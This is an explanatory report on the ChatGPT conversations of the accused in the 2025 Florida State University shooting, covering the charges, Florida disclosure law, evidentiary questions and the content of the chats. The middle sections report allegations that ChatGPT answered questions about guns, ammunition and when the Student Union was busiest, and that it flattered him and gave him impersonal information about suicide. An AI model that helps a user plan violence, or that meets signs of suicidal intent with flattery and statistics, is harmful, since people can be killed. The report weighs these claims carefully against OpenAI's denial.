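# Phoenix Ikner's ChatGPT Conversations Before the 2025 Florida State University Shooting

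## What happened at Florida State University, and who are the officials describing the chats?

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student there, who has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Between March 2024 and the day of the attack, his account exchanged messages with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In April and May 2026 Florida officials, news outlets and the family of one of the dead made public what he had asked. Florida's Attorney General opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and survivors and bereaved families sued the company. The case became a test of what a chatbot should do when a user's questions begin to suggest violence.

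### The attack and the number of wounded

The shooting began shortly before noon in and around the Student Union, a busy building with a food court and a bookstore. It ended about three minutes later, when a campus police officer shot the accused in the face. The two people killed were both on campus for work. Robert Morales was the university's dining coordinator, and Tiru Chabba, who lived in South Carolina, worked for the catering company Aramark Collegiate Hospitality, according to Jordan (2025), in *A plea of not guilty has been filed*.

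Accounts of the attack agree that two people died, but some count five wounded and others six. The Tallahassee Police Department's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), issued that day, explains most of the difference. In it, Lawrence Revell, the city's police chief, said that gunfire had injured five people besides the dead and that a sixth had been hurt while trying to run away.

Later coverage often dropped the distinction. An April 2026 National Public Radio (NPR) story gives five injured in the version Michigan Public carried, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, and six in the version carried by another station, WYSU (2026). FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU shooting report reveals timeline, gunman's actions, his weapons* gives five people injured in its first sentence and later six with gunshot wounds, a figure that fits the police count only if it includes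 the accused.

The accused faces seven counts of attempted murder, a charge that does not require an injury. The police affidavit, the City of Tallahassee's *Probable Cause Template*, identifies these seven victims by their initials. Five survived gunshot wounds, and the gunman targeted the other two without hurting them. He pointed a shotgun at one, but it did not fire, and he chased the other through the food court and shot at her as she fled. The person who got hurt while running away does not appear in the affidavit as a separate victim.

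### The accused and the case against him

The accused studied political science and had spent one semester at FSU after attending Tallahassee State College. His stepmother was a sheriff's deputy in Leon County, which includes Tallahassee. The handgun was her former service weapon. She had bought it when her department changed its equipment, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU police officer shot school shooting suspect while 'straddling' his motorcycle*. The shotgun also came from the family home. The Associated Press reported in News4JAX's *State seeks death penalty for Florida State student* (2025) that a grand jury concluded the accused had stolen both guns, taking the handgun from his father's bedside.

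A grand jury indicted Ikner on 14 May 2025 on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, according to WTXL's *Grand jury indicts FSU shooting suspect on murder, attempted murder charges* (2025). A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. The jurors wrote in their findings that he had acted alone and picked his victims at random. They identified no motive beyond a wish to kill as many people as possible.

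The jurors also found no early warning. The county's schools, the college and the university had no record of threats or of a referral for mental health care. *Hero Cop, Jammed Gun Saved Lives During FSU Shooting, Indictment Reveals* (Caputo, 2025) notes, however, that the jurors had heard of "rude or awkward" remarks. The finding concerns what people and institutions around the accused had noticed or recorded. Press accounts of it mention no chatbot, and nearly a year passed before the public could ask whether his messages to ChatGPT had contained a warning. The jurors' findings rest on evidence that the prosecution chose and presented, and the defence has yet to contest that evidence before a trial jury.

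The accused chose to "stand mute", giving no answer to the charges, and his lawyer entered a not guilty plea for him under Florida's rules of procedure. The plea therefore gives little indication of how the defence will argue. State Attorney Jack Campbell, the elected local prosecutor, had said a day after the indictment that he would seek the death penalty. By 5 June 2025 his office had filed formal notice, alleging that the accused "knowingly created a great risk of death to many persons".

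It is still unclear what the two sides will dispute. According to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time*, the judge, Lance Neff, said at a hearing in May 2026 that video appears to show two of the alleged acts. Campbell later said that the defence was still working on matters that include the accused's mental state, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026), which gives 8 June 2027 as the new trial date. The messages to ChatGPT will matter much more if the dispute is about planning and state of mind than if it is about who fired.

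### The two prosecuting offices

News reports sometimes attribute a view of the chats to "Florida prosecutors", which can mean either of two offices. The offices have different jobs and have behaved very differently in public.

Campbell's office is prosecuting the murder case. Under Florida's constitution, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Florida Constitution*, voters in each judicial circuit elect a state attorney to a four-year term to prosecute cases in that circuit's trial courts. Campbell therefore answers to local voters and does not owe his post to the Attorney General. His office holds the chat records as evidence and has released them, but he has said almost nothing about their contents. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that he confirmed there is evidence concerning ChatGPT but declined to discuss it "until we're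 in the courtroom". He added only, in general terms, that a suspect's exchanges with an AI system often help investigators learn what that person was doing and thinking.

James Uthmeier, Florida's Attorney General and chief legal officer, is investigating OpenAI but is not trying the accused. He appoints the head of the Office of Statewide Prosecution, a criminal unit under him that handles offences affecting two or more judicial circuits, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. On 21 April 2026 he announced that the unit had made an initial review of the chat logs and had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. In the announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

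At a press conference in Tampa the same day, Uthmeier said the accused had sought advice in the chats on what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with it and when to go to campus to encounter more people. He also conceded, as Michigan Public reported, that he did not know whether OpenAI was criminally liable, though this got less attention than the remark about murder charges.

The contrast between the two men is probably due in part to their different tasks. Campbell needs a conviction that will stand, and he has said that he would rather give the case time now than risk problems on appeal. The defence could use anything he said about the messages to argue that publicity had tainted the jury. Uthmeier is making a public as well as a legal case against a company, so he has less reason for restraint. His office's announcement calls the accused "the gunman who opened fire", without "alleged",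 eleven months after the plea of not guilty. Campbell has offered no interpretation of the chats, and his silence is not evidence that he disagrees with Uthmeier's.

### ChatGPT and its stored conversations

ChatGPT answers typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. The model normally receives the earlier messages in a conversation along with each new one, so its replies can depend on them. People use ChatGPT for homework, recipes, computer code and much else. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to WTXL's *Florida attorney general opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting chats*.

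Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already separated it from the account or must keep it longer for security or legal reasons. Temporary chats follow different rules. This retention explains how investigators could obtain more than a year of the accused's messages. Such a record may still be incomplete, because a user can delete a conversation long before anyone has a reason to preserve it.

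ChatGPT can store a conversation without using it in later ones. In February 2024, OpenAI announced a memory feature that lets ChatGPT keep selected facts about a user, called saved memories, and use them in new conversations. On 10 April 2025, a week before the shooting, the company extended the feature so that replies could draw on all of a user's past chats. At first only paying customers had the extension, as Willison (2025) recorded at the time. Free users had only saved memories until 3 June 2025, when a lighter version of the extension began to reach them. Even with every setting on, ChatGPT does not carry over every detail, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*.

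How much of the accused's history ChatGPT could have used on 17 April therefore depends on his account type and settings. This matters for judging the replies because a question about when a building is busiest looks less harmless beside questions about guns than it does alone. The case for expecting a different answer is stronger if the model had access to both.

### What kinds of source exist, and how much each can bear

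The released messages are the best evidence of what the accused asked and what ChatGPT answered, because they date from the time of the events and nobody wrote them with a lawsuit in mind. NPR reported, citing court filings, that more than 200 AI messages were entered into evidence. A message log shows what someone typed into an account, but tying the account to a person takes further proof, and OpenAI describes this one only as "believed to be associated with the suspect". A question also doesn't establish why someone asked it, though a run of questions on the same day may suggest a purpose.

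Most readers learn about the messages from press reports. A report that quotes an exchange word for word, with its time and the reply, is nearly as good as the log. Summaries are weaker because small changes of wording can present a disputed claim as fact. For example, the text of WYSU's NPR story attributes to the Attorney General the claim that the accused "consulted" ChatGPT, but the summary above it states as fact that he "used ChatGPT to help plan the attack". Many stations also carry the same agency or network story, so ten matching reports may all come from one piece of reporting.

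The police affidavit sets out grounds for an arrest and draws on video and witnesses for its account of the shooting, but it does not cover the chats. Uthmeier and OpenAI disagree about the messages. Uthmeier says ChatGPT gave advice on how to kill. Kate Waters, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told NPR that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Uthmeier's office has since brought a civil suit against OpenAI on the state's behalf and the company is defending itself. Their statements are good evidence of their positions and of steps such as opening an investigation, but they cannot replace the text of the chats as evidence of what was said.

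Civil complaints need the most caution. A complaint opens a lawsuit and sets out the facts as the plaintiff's lawyers intend to prove them. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor filed a federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. The claim in that headline is an allegation, not a court finding. Lawyers select the exchanges that help their client and leave out the dull or awkward ones. A complaint can still be useful where it reproduces messages that newspapers have not printed, provided readers separate the quoted words from the argument around them and check them against the released records.

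## How did the chat records enter the murder case and become public?

The chat records were in the prosecution's file for most of the year after the shooting. For perhaps eight months of that time, anyone could have requested a copy under Florida law.

### How investigators obtained the messages

After learning of the attack "in late April 2025", OpenAI identified an account that it believed to be the suspect's, a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*, a story by the Tallahassee television station WCTV. The spokesperson said the company then "proactively shared this information with law enforcement" and cooperated with the authorities.

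"Late April" seems to refer to when OpenAI learned of the shooting, which took place on 17 April. The company has not said on which day it found the account or contacted police. Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news outlet, asked OpenAI when it contacted police and how its reporting system works, but the company did not answer. If OpenAI made contact within days, investigators knew about the account before the grand jury indicted the accused on 14 May 2025. It is also unclear whether the company volunteered the messages themselves or only pointed police to the account.

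State Attorney Jack Campbell has described only in general terms how his office gathers AI chat records. In WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*, he was asked about privacy laws that might keep such records out of a case. He said some of that law was still evolving, but investigators search for and collect these records as they do any other evidence. He compared this to reading someone's diary, "a 1960s technology that's still very invasive", and said his side relies on warrants, subpoenas and other methods with judicial approval.

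Campbell did not specify which of those methods produced the ChatGPT messages. The difference could matter later because a judge must find probable cause to believe a search will turn up evidence of a crime before issuing a search warrant, while a subpoena usually requires much less. If the defence wanted to keep the messages from the jury because of how the state got them, it would start with the warrant or subpoena.

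The diary comparison is also weak because a diary normally stays with its writer, while ChatGPT conversations are stored on a company's servers. American courts have traditionally given less protection to information that people hand to a business. The US Supreme Court narrowed that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) by requiring a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location. It is still unclear how far the same reasoning protects conversations with a chatbot.

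### The discovery filing of 31 July 2025

The defence received the messages through discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side discloses its evidence to the other. In Florida, a criminal defendant can choose whether to take part. A defendant who files a notice of discovery can see the state's evidence but must disclose evidence in return, so some defence lawyers prefer not to file one.

The accused's first lawyers, from the public defender's office, initially stayed out. At a hearing on 16 July 2025, assistant public defender Peter Mills told Judge Lance Neff that the team had reversed course and would file the necessary papers, according to Sutherland (2025), in *A trial date is set for accused FSU gunman Phoenix Ikner*. WUSF's *Florida State student accused in a mass shooting* (2025) reports that Mills also said he was still investigating the case, which had extensive surveillance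 video and many witnesses. Campbell said the change might delay the trial, but he was content with that because he wanted the accused to be ready.

The prosecution's answer is dated 31 July 2025. According to WCTV, it referred to more than 270 OpenAI photos and ChatGPT conversations, which court records list as exhibits. Florida's rules give prosecutors 15 days to respond to a notice of discovery, and 31 July was 15 days after the hearing. The defence therefore probably filed its notice on or around the day Mills announced it, although press reports do not give the filing date.

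A jury may not see every item on that list. Florida's discovery rule requires prosecutors to disclose the evidence they plan to use at trial, along with any written or recorded statements by the defendant and any papers or objects that came from him. Campbell therefore had to disclose Ikner's messages whether or not he wanted to rely on them.

### Why Florida law opened the messages to the press

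Florida treats government records as public unless a statute exempts them. Section 119.07(1)(a), in the Florida Senate's *Chapter 119 Public Records* (2025), gives any person the right to inspect and copy these records. An official who refuses a request must identify the exemption that applies.

One such exemption, section 119.071(2)(c)1, covers "active criminal investigative information". Information counts as active while it relates directly to a pending prosecution or appeal, under section 119.011(3)(d). Under those two provisions alone, the messages would have stayed closed until the murder case was over.

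A third provision, however, section 119.011(3)(c)5, removes the exemption from any document that the state gives, or is legally required to give, to the person arrested. Reporters can therefore generally obtain the evidence once the defence has it. In *Times Publishing Co. v. State*, Canady (2005) applied this principle for a Florida appeal court in another murder case, after a trial judge had withheld some discovery material from a newspaper publisher.

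In *City of Miami v. Post-Newsweek Stations Florida, Inc* (Ramirez, 2002), a majority of another appeal court held that documents lose their exemption from public disclosure when the prosecutor releases them to the defendant, not when the defendant requests them. The mayor of Miami, facing a battery charge, had asked for discovery but withdrew the request before receiving anything, so the majority ruled that the material remained exempt. A dissenting judge thought the request was enough, because the statute also covers documents the state is "required" to give the defendant. In the FSU case the prosecution did respond to the request, so the messages became available to the public once the defence received them, probably in the summer of 2025.

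Courts can still seal parts of a file. Canady lists a defendant's right to a fair trial and the privacy of people outside the case as possible grounds. In the case he was deciding, the defendant asked the trial judge to seal everything. The judge refused but temporarily sealed portions that might have prejudiced a jury. Ikner's lawyers could have made a similar request, but the early stories from WCTV, WTXL, Florida Phoenix and the Orlando station WKMG don't mention one.

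Outsiders mentioned in the evidence are in a harder position. In *Post-Newsweek Stations v. Doe*, Florida's Supreme Court considered whether a person could ask a judge to keep the names of a prostitution defendant's clients from the press. People outside a case can make such a request, but they must know that the file mentions them and prove that closure is necessary to protect their privacy. In a separate opinion, a judge who agreed with Canady's result called it "grossly unjust" that intimate and unverified claims could come out about people who had no warning. The chat records raise the same problem, since Florida Phoenix found sexual remarks in them about a fellow student, a minor and members of Ikner's family.

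Campbell's release of the messages is weak evidence of what he thinks about them, because he had little legal basis for refusing reporters' requests once the defence had the messages and no judge had sealed them. The release is consistent with his refusal to discuss the evidence before trial, which Tampa Bay 28 also reported.

### The releases of April 2026

The messages became news shortly before the first anniversary of the shooting. On Monday 6 April 2026, lawyers for Robert Morales's family announced that they would sue over ChatGPT's part in the attack. WTXL's *Attorneys for Florida State University shooting victim to file lawsuit against ChatGPT* quotes them as having "been advised" that the accused was in constant communication with the chatbot, and as having "reason to believe" that it might have advised him on how to commit the crimes. This wording suggests that the lawyers were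 relying on what others had told them and had not yet gone through the messages. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victims to Sue ChatGPT* (2026), a summary dated the same day, wrongly describes the suit in one passage as already filed.

WCTV obtained the chat logs from Campbell's office and published extracts alongside the lawyers' statement. Its report came out between 6 April and 9 April, when Caputo (2026), in *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting*, credited the station with being first to report the logs. WTXL also reported on what it called thousands of records from the State Attorney's Office.

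On Thursday 9 April, Attorney General Uthmeier said in a video on social media that ChatGPT "may have likely been used to assist the murderer", and he announced an investigation of OpenAI that would also cover child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of suicide. His office declined to tell Caputo whether the investigation was criminal or civil. It is unclear whether Uthmeier's staff had read the messages by then or were responding to the week's news.

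WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) appeared the same day. The station (also known as News 6 and ClickOrlando) had obtained more than a year's worth of exchanges through a public records request to the State Attorney's Office. The phrase "court records" in its headline could mislead, because the messages came from a prosecutor's file and a judge had not ruled on whether they were authentic or admissible.

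After Uthmeier's first announcement, Florida Phoenix published a longer review using more than 13,000 messages supplied by Campbell's office. The messages went back to March 2024, and the review covers Ikner's everyday use of ChatGPT as well as the morning of the shooting. News4JAX reported the same total in *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect’s ChatGPT messages*, a story for the anniversary on 17 April.

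Uthmeier's prosecutors had done an initial review of the logs by 21 April, when he announced the criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Campbell's office also released body camera video, emergency call recordings and other evidence from the day of the attack, according to Police1's *Florida State University campus shooting records show police response*. Most of that material concerns the police response.

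### What the different totals count

News reports give at least three figures for the size of the chat records. They look inconsistent mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 13,000 | Florida Phoenix; News4JAX | Individual messages between the accused's account and ChatGPT, from March 2024 to 17 April 2025 |
| More than 270 | WCTV | OpenAI photos and ChatGPT conversations on the list of exhibits |
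| More than 200 | Michigan Public, carrying NPR | "AI messages" that court filings place in evidence |

The counts of 270 exhibits and 13,000 messages are compatible, because one exhibit may be a whole conversation with dozens of questions and answers. If the exhibits cover the full log, they average about 48 messages each, and the conversations must average more than that because some exhibits are images. Over roughly 13 months, 13,000 messages come to about 33 a day. Around half of those would be ChatGPT's replies, so Ikner typed perhaps 16 or 17 messages a day. Florida Phoenix similarly found that he used the chatbot almost daily, for homework and clothes as well as for darker subjects.

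NPR's figure is the hardest to trace. It most likely comes from the same list of exhibits, either rounded down or without the photos, with "messages" used loosely to mean conversations. The phrase "entered into evidence" is also imprecise, because exhibits listed before a trial become evidence for the jury only if the judge admits them. WKMG's "thousands of conversations" probably refers to individual messages or exchanges, because the exhibit list is far too short to contain thousands of full conversations.

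The figure of 13,000 shows how much the accused relied on ChatGPT, but not how many of the messages concern violence. The questions from the last morning are a very small part of the record.

### How the messages could matter at trial

Campbell has said that AI records often reveal a suspect's actions and thinking, but he was speaking generally and has not applied the remark to this case. Ikner's lawyer did not respond to Florida Phoenix's request for comment, and the defence appears to have made no public statement about ChatGPT. News4JAX reported in April 2026 that the authorities were still examining whether Ikner had planned the attack and what part, if any, the chats had played. Any account of how the prosecution and defence will use the messages is therefore an inference from Florida law.

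The two murder counts require proof of premeditation unless the prosecution relies on another route to first-degree murder. Under section 782.04 of the Florida Statutes, a killing qualifies if it comes from a "premeditated design" to kill the victim or any other human being. The state does not have to show that the gunman chose Morales or Tiru Chabba in advance, which matters because the grand jury found that he picked his victims at random. The state also does not have to prove a long period of planning, because Florida's standard jury instructions require only a conscious decision to kill and enough time to reflect on it, with no set minimum.

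Questions about a shooting at FSU, sent to ChatGPT hours before the attack, could help the prosecution prove that it was premeditated. Prosecutors may not need them, since the guns and the video could persuade a jury without the messages. The messages would be more useful if the defence argued that the accused had acted on impulse.

Before a jury sees any message, the prosecution must offer enough evidence for jurors to find that the accused typed it. An account in his name, personal details in the messages, or data from his phone would help. Section 90.803(18) of Florida's evidence code then allows the state to use a party's own statements against him. The hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, would likely not bar ChatGPT's replies. It applies to statements by persons, and the prosecution would probably offer the replies only to show what the accused had read.

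The judge can also exclude messages. Section 90.403 excludes evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and section 90.404 bars evidence of other acts when it is relevant only to show bad character. Much of what the accused wrote about sex and politics could turn a jury against him without helping to prove that he planned an attack. If the prosecution used short extracts, section 90.108 would let the defence ask for other parts of the same conversation that the jury should in fairness consider.

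In September 2026, Campbell spoke of issues about the accused's "mental status" but did not say which legal question he meant. He may have meant competence, which is whether a defendant can currently understand the proceedings and work with his lawyers. A judge could learn fairly little about that from messages sent in 2024 and 2025.

Section 775.027 of the Florida Statutes requires a defendant claiming insanity to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a mental infirmity, disease or defect kept him from knowing, at the time of the crime, what he was doing, what its consequences were, or that it was wrong. WCTV reported that Ikner asked ChatGPT whether most school shooters are convicted. The prosecution could present that question as a sign that he knew how the law would regard such an act, while a defence expert might present it as part of a longer history of illness. A disorder short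 of insanity would be of limited use to the defence at this stage, because Florida's Supreme Court held in *Chestnut v. State* (1989) that defendants cannot use evidence of such a condition to argue that they were unable to premeditate.

The messages could matter most if the jury convicts Ikner and has to consider the death penalty. Under section 921.141, the jurors must first agree unanimously that the state has proved at least one aggravating factor. Since 2023, eight of the twelve votes have then been enough to recommend death, and the judge makes the final decision. In his notice, Campbell alleges that Ikner knowingly created a great risk of death to many people. Ikner asked ChatGPT when the Student Union was busiest, which bears directly on whether he acted knowingly.

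Another aggravating factor applies to murders that are "cold, calculated, and premeditated". For this factor, Florida's courts look beyond ordinary premeditation for calm reflection and a careful plan. A series of practical questions could support such a finding, but WCTV also found expressions of suicidal feeling from the same morning, which the defence could argue show turmoil rather than calm.

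The defence may also want the jury to read the records. Under the same statute, jurors must weigh mitigating factors, including extreme mental or emotional disturbance, a substantially impaired capacity to obey the law, and the defendant's age (Ikner was 20). Florida Phoenix found suicidal remarks in the chats going back to March 2024. Hearsay rules are looser at sentencing, so the defence might be able to introduce messages at that stage that it could not easily use while the jury was deciding guilt. Campbell and the defence could end up relying on different parts of the same conversations.

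### The trial date

Judge Neff originally scheduled jury selection for 3 November 2025. The public defender's office then withdrew because of a conflict of interest (Payne, 2025, *Trial for the Florida State mass shooting suspect is postponed a year*). A new lawyer, Blake Johnson, took over in September, and Neff moved the trial to 30 March 2026.

Johnson's team soon asked to delay the trial. According to WTXL's *Judge grants motion to delay trial of suspected FSU shooter* (2025), they wanted more time because his office was preparing four capital cases for 2026, one of which had jury selection that would overlap with this trial, and because the evidence included more than 200 witnesses and thousands of hours of video. On 1 October 2025, Neff agreed to move the trial to 19 October 2026.

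That date came into doubt in the spring, when Neff was promoted to an appeals court, but Florida's Supreme Court ordered him to stay on the case. At a hearing on 26 May 2026, Johnson again asked for more time, and lawyers told the court that they might need to question witnesses in Norway because of Ikner's ties there. "No one is guaranteed forever to put on a defense," Neff said, according to ClickOrlando, and he reminded the lawyers that victims also have a right to see the case resolved.

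The trial was nevertheless postponed again in early September 2026, to 8 June 2027. According to WTXL, Campbell cited the defence's unfinished work and the time his office would need to respond to any new defence experts. He did not mention the chat records as a cause. He expects the trial to last about three weeks, with hundreds of potential witnesses, some of whom have since left Tallahassee. News coverage up to early December 2026 includes no later ruling on the date.

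## What did the accused discuss with ChatGPT in the year before the shooting?

Most of what the accused typed to ChatGPT between March 2024 and 16 April 2025 had no evident connection to violence. The public knows these messages through extracts and summaries, mainly from reporters at Florida Phoenix and WKMG who obtained the log. A third account is *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the federal complaint that Tiru Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed on 10 May 2026. The complaint mostly paraphrases the earlier conversations, and the ChatGPT replies it quotes at length are all from the day of the attack.

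### Homework, clothes and video games

The accused used ChatGPT almost daily for help with homework, relationships, haircuts, clothes and losing weight, according to Florida Phoenix. Several times a month he uploaded pictures of himself or his clothes and asked whether he looked fat or ugly, or what he should wear. At one point he was preoccupied with a "church girl". He decided to look like a "church boy" and considered dyeing his hair to match hers. ChatGPT also drafted messages for him to send to women on Instagram and GroupMe, a group-messaging app.

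Joshi's lawyers describe much the same routine, adding workout plans and help with Ikner's decision to attend FSU. They say later conversations made it clear that he was a student there. They also describe ChatGPT as friendly and flattering, and argue that it gained his trust.

The accused often discussed video games with ChatGPT. WKMG found that he asked several times for an analysis of Isaac Clarke, the main character of the horror game *Dead Space*, and once for a comparison between Clarke and himself. He also asked about the military shooting game *Call of Duty*. Joshi's lawyers write that ChatGPT "bonded" with him over the game's characters, while WKMG lists his questions about its terrorist plotlines under his interest in terrorism.

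The records also include sexual material, some of it concerning a minor.

### Loneliness, depression and suicide

Florida Phoenix dates Ikner's first suicidal remarks to late March 2024, the month the records begin, so we can't tell from them when these feelings started or whether they had worsened. Ikner told ChatGPT that women hated him because he was ugly, and he complained that society held his height against him. He often brought up a fellow student he had dated in March 2024. She had blocked him on social media, and he sometimes worried that he might be stalking her without meaning to.

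He also called himself an "incel", short for "involuntarily celibate", a term associated with online groups hostile to women and one that several killers have identified with. The label could be misleading here, because Florida Phoenix found little animosity towards women in his messages. He was more scornful of men, whom he thought boring and less capable of empathy.

When Ikner asked about his own mental health, ChatGPT sometimes said it could not diagnose him, then listed the clinical symptoms of depression and suggested a counsellor, according to WKMG. Joshi's complaint is less favourable to OpenAI. It says ChatGPT "confirmed some of his symptoms" and advised him to find a therapist. Both accounts could describe the same replies.

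ChatGPT tended to answer more impersonally when Ikner asked about suicide as a subject. He asked how police investigate suicides, how FSU handles them and how people in Tallahassee hear about them. According to Joshi's lawyers, he also asked whether a suicide would make the local news, and then whether an FSU student's would. They say ChatGPT often responded with statistics or information about how suicide affects other people, and only occasionally with a crisis line. WKMG described the replies somewhat more favorably, finding that they often moved between concern for him and the sort of text a web search might return.

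A few days before the shooting, the accused told ChatGPT that he was struggling with his mental health. Its supportive reply mentioned that he had recently become a Christian, according to the complaint. Joshi's lawyers take this as proof that ChatGPT had some memory of him. It probably did, although the detail could have come from a saved memory, from OpenAI's newer search of past chats or from earlier in the same conversation. Florida Phoenix describes a March 2025 exchange in which ChatGPT seemed not to connect an important fact he had given it months before. The evidence suggests that only some personal details carried over, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT could draw on the whole year's messages.

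On the night of 16 April he wrote that he believed God had given up on him. Florida Phoenix does not report the reply.

### Timothy McVeigh, fascism and terrorism

The accused asked ChatGPT at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in 1995 by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in what he saw as retaliation against an oppressive government. According to WKMG, the accused asked in 2024 whether the bombing was justified and whether McVeigh had been right. Florida Phoenix places the question "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" nearly a year before the shooting, so he probably sent it in the spring or early summer of 2024. A couple of months after that first conversation, he asked what made the American Revolution different from modern terrorism. He asked about McVeigh again in August and October, which must have been in 2024 because the records cover no other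 autumn.

These questions have an innocent explanation. The accused was studying political science, where how to tell a revolutionary from a terrorist is a standard topic. The McVeigh question is also worded like his alternative history questions, in which he repeatedly asked what would have happened if the Confederacy had won the American Civil War or Germany had won the Second World War.

Florida Phoenix reports that he described himself as a Baptist who hated Israel and identified with fascists. These statements are harder to explain as coursework or curiosity than his questions are, because they express views, even if a lonely 20-year-old might exaggerate them. Neither news account describes how ChatGPT answered the McVeigh questions, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT challenged the idea that the bombing could be justified.

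*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* also lists, without dates, several political topics, including Hitler, the Nazis, Christian nationalism, the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and how different ideologies regard Jewish and Black people. The accused also asked about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump, including who the would-be assassins were and what would have happened if one had succeeded. Two such attempts were major news in 2024, and the second took place in Florida.

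Joshi's lawyers also say Ikner discussed using "violence or terroristic acts to foment political change", but they quote no message to support this. The phrase may refer to exchanges that reporters have not described, or it may be a stronger description of his questions about McVeigh and the Revolution.

### The questions of March 2025

In March 2025, the month before the attack, the accused asked ChatGPT about terrorism and then about school shootings. WKMG reports that he asked what terrorism is, how it relates to mass shootings and who America's notable terrorists were. He then asked whether the killers at Columbine High School in 1999 and Virginia Tech in 2007 were considered terrorists. According to Joshi's complaint, ChatGPT told him that the Columbine killers were not terrorists as such. That is a conventional answer, since most definitions of terrorism require a political or ideological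 aim.

Joshi's lawyers list two more attacks that Ikner discussed that month: the 2023 shooting at the Covenant School in Nashville and a 2014 shooting at FSU, in which a gunman wounded three people at the university library before police killed him. The FSU shooting matters more because it happened on the campus where Ikner studied, though an FSU student might also look it up for innocent reasons.

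The complaint is much less clear about when Ikner discussed guns. Joshi's lawyers describe "numerous conversations" about ammunition, suppressors, handling weapons and the lethality of wounds. They also say he uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns and ammunition "at different times", and ChatGPT identified what they showed. Reporters have placed some of the gun questions on the morning of the attack, but the complaint does not specify when he sent the photographs or whether any of the other gun conversations took place weeks before the attack.

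### Which topics came from officials

Florida officials have said little about most of the messages from that year, and Campbell has not discussed any specific message. On 21 April 2026, Uthmeier focused on practical matters such as ammunition and timing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026) also reported. WLRN (2026) lists the encouragement of suicide among his concerns on 9 April, but this was a general complaint about OpenAI's products, and he did not say he had found it in these messages.

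Reporters, and then Joshi's lawyers, made public the questions about McVeigh, the fascist sympathies and the March 2025 conversations. Other details, including the questions about the Trump assassination attempts and the 2014 FSU shooting, have come only from her complaint.

Uthmeier's office raised the political material on 1 June 2026 in the state's civil suit, Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). The suit lists Hitler, the Nazis, political violence, the assassination attempts and the Oklahoma City bombing. It attributes these subjects to a complaint by "one victim's widow", so the state's list does not independently confirm hers. Uthmeier's prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs by April, but his civil lawyers may have preferred to cite a public document instead of evidence from a criminal investigation.

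### How much of the record is alarming?

No one has published a count of the messages by subject, but the press accounts and Joshi's complaint allow a rough estimate. Excluding the last day and the undated gun conversations, they quote or individually describe about two dozen of Ikner's questions and remarks on suicide, terrorism, political killing or school shootings. With ChatGPT's replies, that is about 50 messages, or 0.4 per cent of the 13,000. If the true number were ten times as high, the share would still be under 4 per cent.

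That estimate could be far too high or too low, because reporters choose the most striking exchanges and have no reason to list every similar one. Florida Phoenix refers to a "string" of suicidal admissions, and Joshi's lawyers to "numerous questions" about suicide, but neither gives a number. A count would also depend on whether it included exchanges about fascism, alternative history and the plot of *Call of Duty*.

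It is also not entirely clear how Florida Phoenix got its copy of the messages. Its April story credited the State Attorney's Office, but a month later its article *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (Waagmeester, 2026) said that Robert Morales's family had supplied them. The difference would matter if the family had supplied only some of the messages, but that seems unlikely because News4JAX gives the same total and attributes it to the State Attorney's Office.

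Joshi's lawyer, Bakari Sellers, spoke of 16,000 "disturbing chats", according to *Family of FSU shooting victim files lawsuit* (Zaru, 2026). That total is higher than the one reporters found, and FOX 35's *ChatGPT lawsuit* spreads it over roughly 18 months, several months longer than the released log covers. The word "disturbing" is a bigger problem than the total, because his own client's complaint describes ordinary conversations about homework, exercise and hairstyles.

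Even one clear threat among 13,000 messages would need attention. But the proportion also matters, because someone who reads only the published extracts sees the troubling messages side by side, when they were spread over 13 months among thousands about other things. The accused's account averaged about 1,000 messages a month, so even the March 2025 questions were probably a small part of that month's use.

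### A developing plan, or hindsight?

Joshi's lawyers argue that the conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Ikner was planning imminent harm. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The lawyers' claim covers messages from both the day of the attack and the year before it, and the earlier messages support it much less than those from that day.

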